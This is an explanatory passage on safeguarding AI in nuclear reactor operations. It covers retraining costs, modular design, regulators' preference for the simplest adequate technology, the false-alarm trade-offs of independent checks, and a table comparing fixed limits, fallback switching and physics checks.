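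Fast models also need new training data when the reactor changes. If each of the 2,500 simulations for PUR-1's neutron flux model took the typical two hours, the full set would take 5,000 hours of computing, or nearly seven months if run one after another. A similar model for a power reactor might need a new set after each refuelling. *Artificial Intelligence in Reactor Physics* points to DeepONets, a type of neural network that reduces the need for constant retraining. The owner would still have to test a DeepONet under the new conditions.

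The regulators suggest dividing an AI system into small modules with separate functions, so engineers can trace a fault to one module and isolate it. This makes repairs easier, but a new version of one module can change the inputs to the next. Adelard therefore wants owners to keep records of the training data, the training method and the finished model, so staff know which version each test covered.

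### The simplest adequate technology

The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC point out that engineering standards call for the most appropriate technology for a task, in its simplest possible form. They add that AI may needlessly complicate a straightforward system. The checks around an AI also add complexity, so each one should catch enough errors to justify its false alarms and upkeep.

In the alarm example, the first check raises 53 false alarms a year and misses about one error every four years. A second check with the same error rates would add another 53 false alarms a year. If it failed independently of the first, it would catch 95 per cent of the errors that the first one missed. If designers instead lowered the first check's threshold until it raised the same number of extra false alarms, it would catch only about a third as many of those errors. Adding a second check is therefore better than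 lowering the threshold, unless the second check shares the first one's weaknesses.

Few owners would find a third independent check worthwhile, because it would add another 53 false alarms a year and catch only one more error in about 80 years.

Owners should also compare the whole arrangement with a plant that does not use AI. Suppose the AI saves 2.4 MW at the cooling-water pump, but a fixed timetable based on river temperature would save 2.2 MW. The AI's added benefit is then 0.2 MW, worth about $88,000 a year at $50 per megawatt-hour. If reviewing tests takes 300 hours a year at $150 an hour, that review costs $45,000, and the owner must still pay for the physics model, the monitors and the engineers who respond to alarms.

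### Choosing an arrangement

Owners can combine arrangements, for example by putting fixed limits around an optimiser and using a physics model to check its larger changes. The table compares what each arrangement offers on its own.

| Arrangement | What it catches | What it misses | Delay | Evidence needed | Decisions it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits | Values outside a range and forbidden actions | Wrong values within the range | Almost none | Least: tests around each limit, and proof that every permitted combination is safe | Simple settings, such as a pump's speed |
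| Fallback switching | A plant approaching the edge of its safe conditions | Poor control within those conditions, and changes faster than the assumed worst case | Usually seconds, which the threshold must allow for | Moderate: a worst-case analysis and a verified fallback controller | Continuous control of temperature or flow |
| Physics check | Estimates, diagnoses and plans that conflict with the physics | Errors within the tolerance or shared with the physics model | Less than a second to several hours | High: validation for each type of event, with known uncertainties | Power estimates, fault diagnoses and planned actions |
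| Combined physics and learned model | Nothing by itself, though it can make predictions more accurate | Its own errors, including those in its physics part | Almost none | High: tests across the full range of use, and a separate check | Predictions from limited data, such as critical heat flux |
| AI as secondary analysis | Faults that the conventional analysis overlooks | Faults that both analyses overlook, and bad advice that staff accept | Minutes to days | Lower if the AI can only prompt investigation, much higher if it can relax a limit | Early warnings and maintenance planning |
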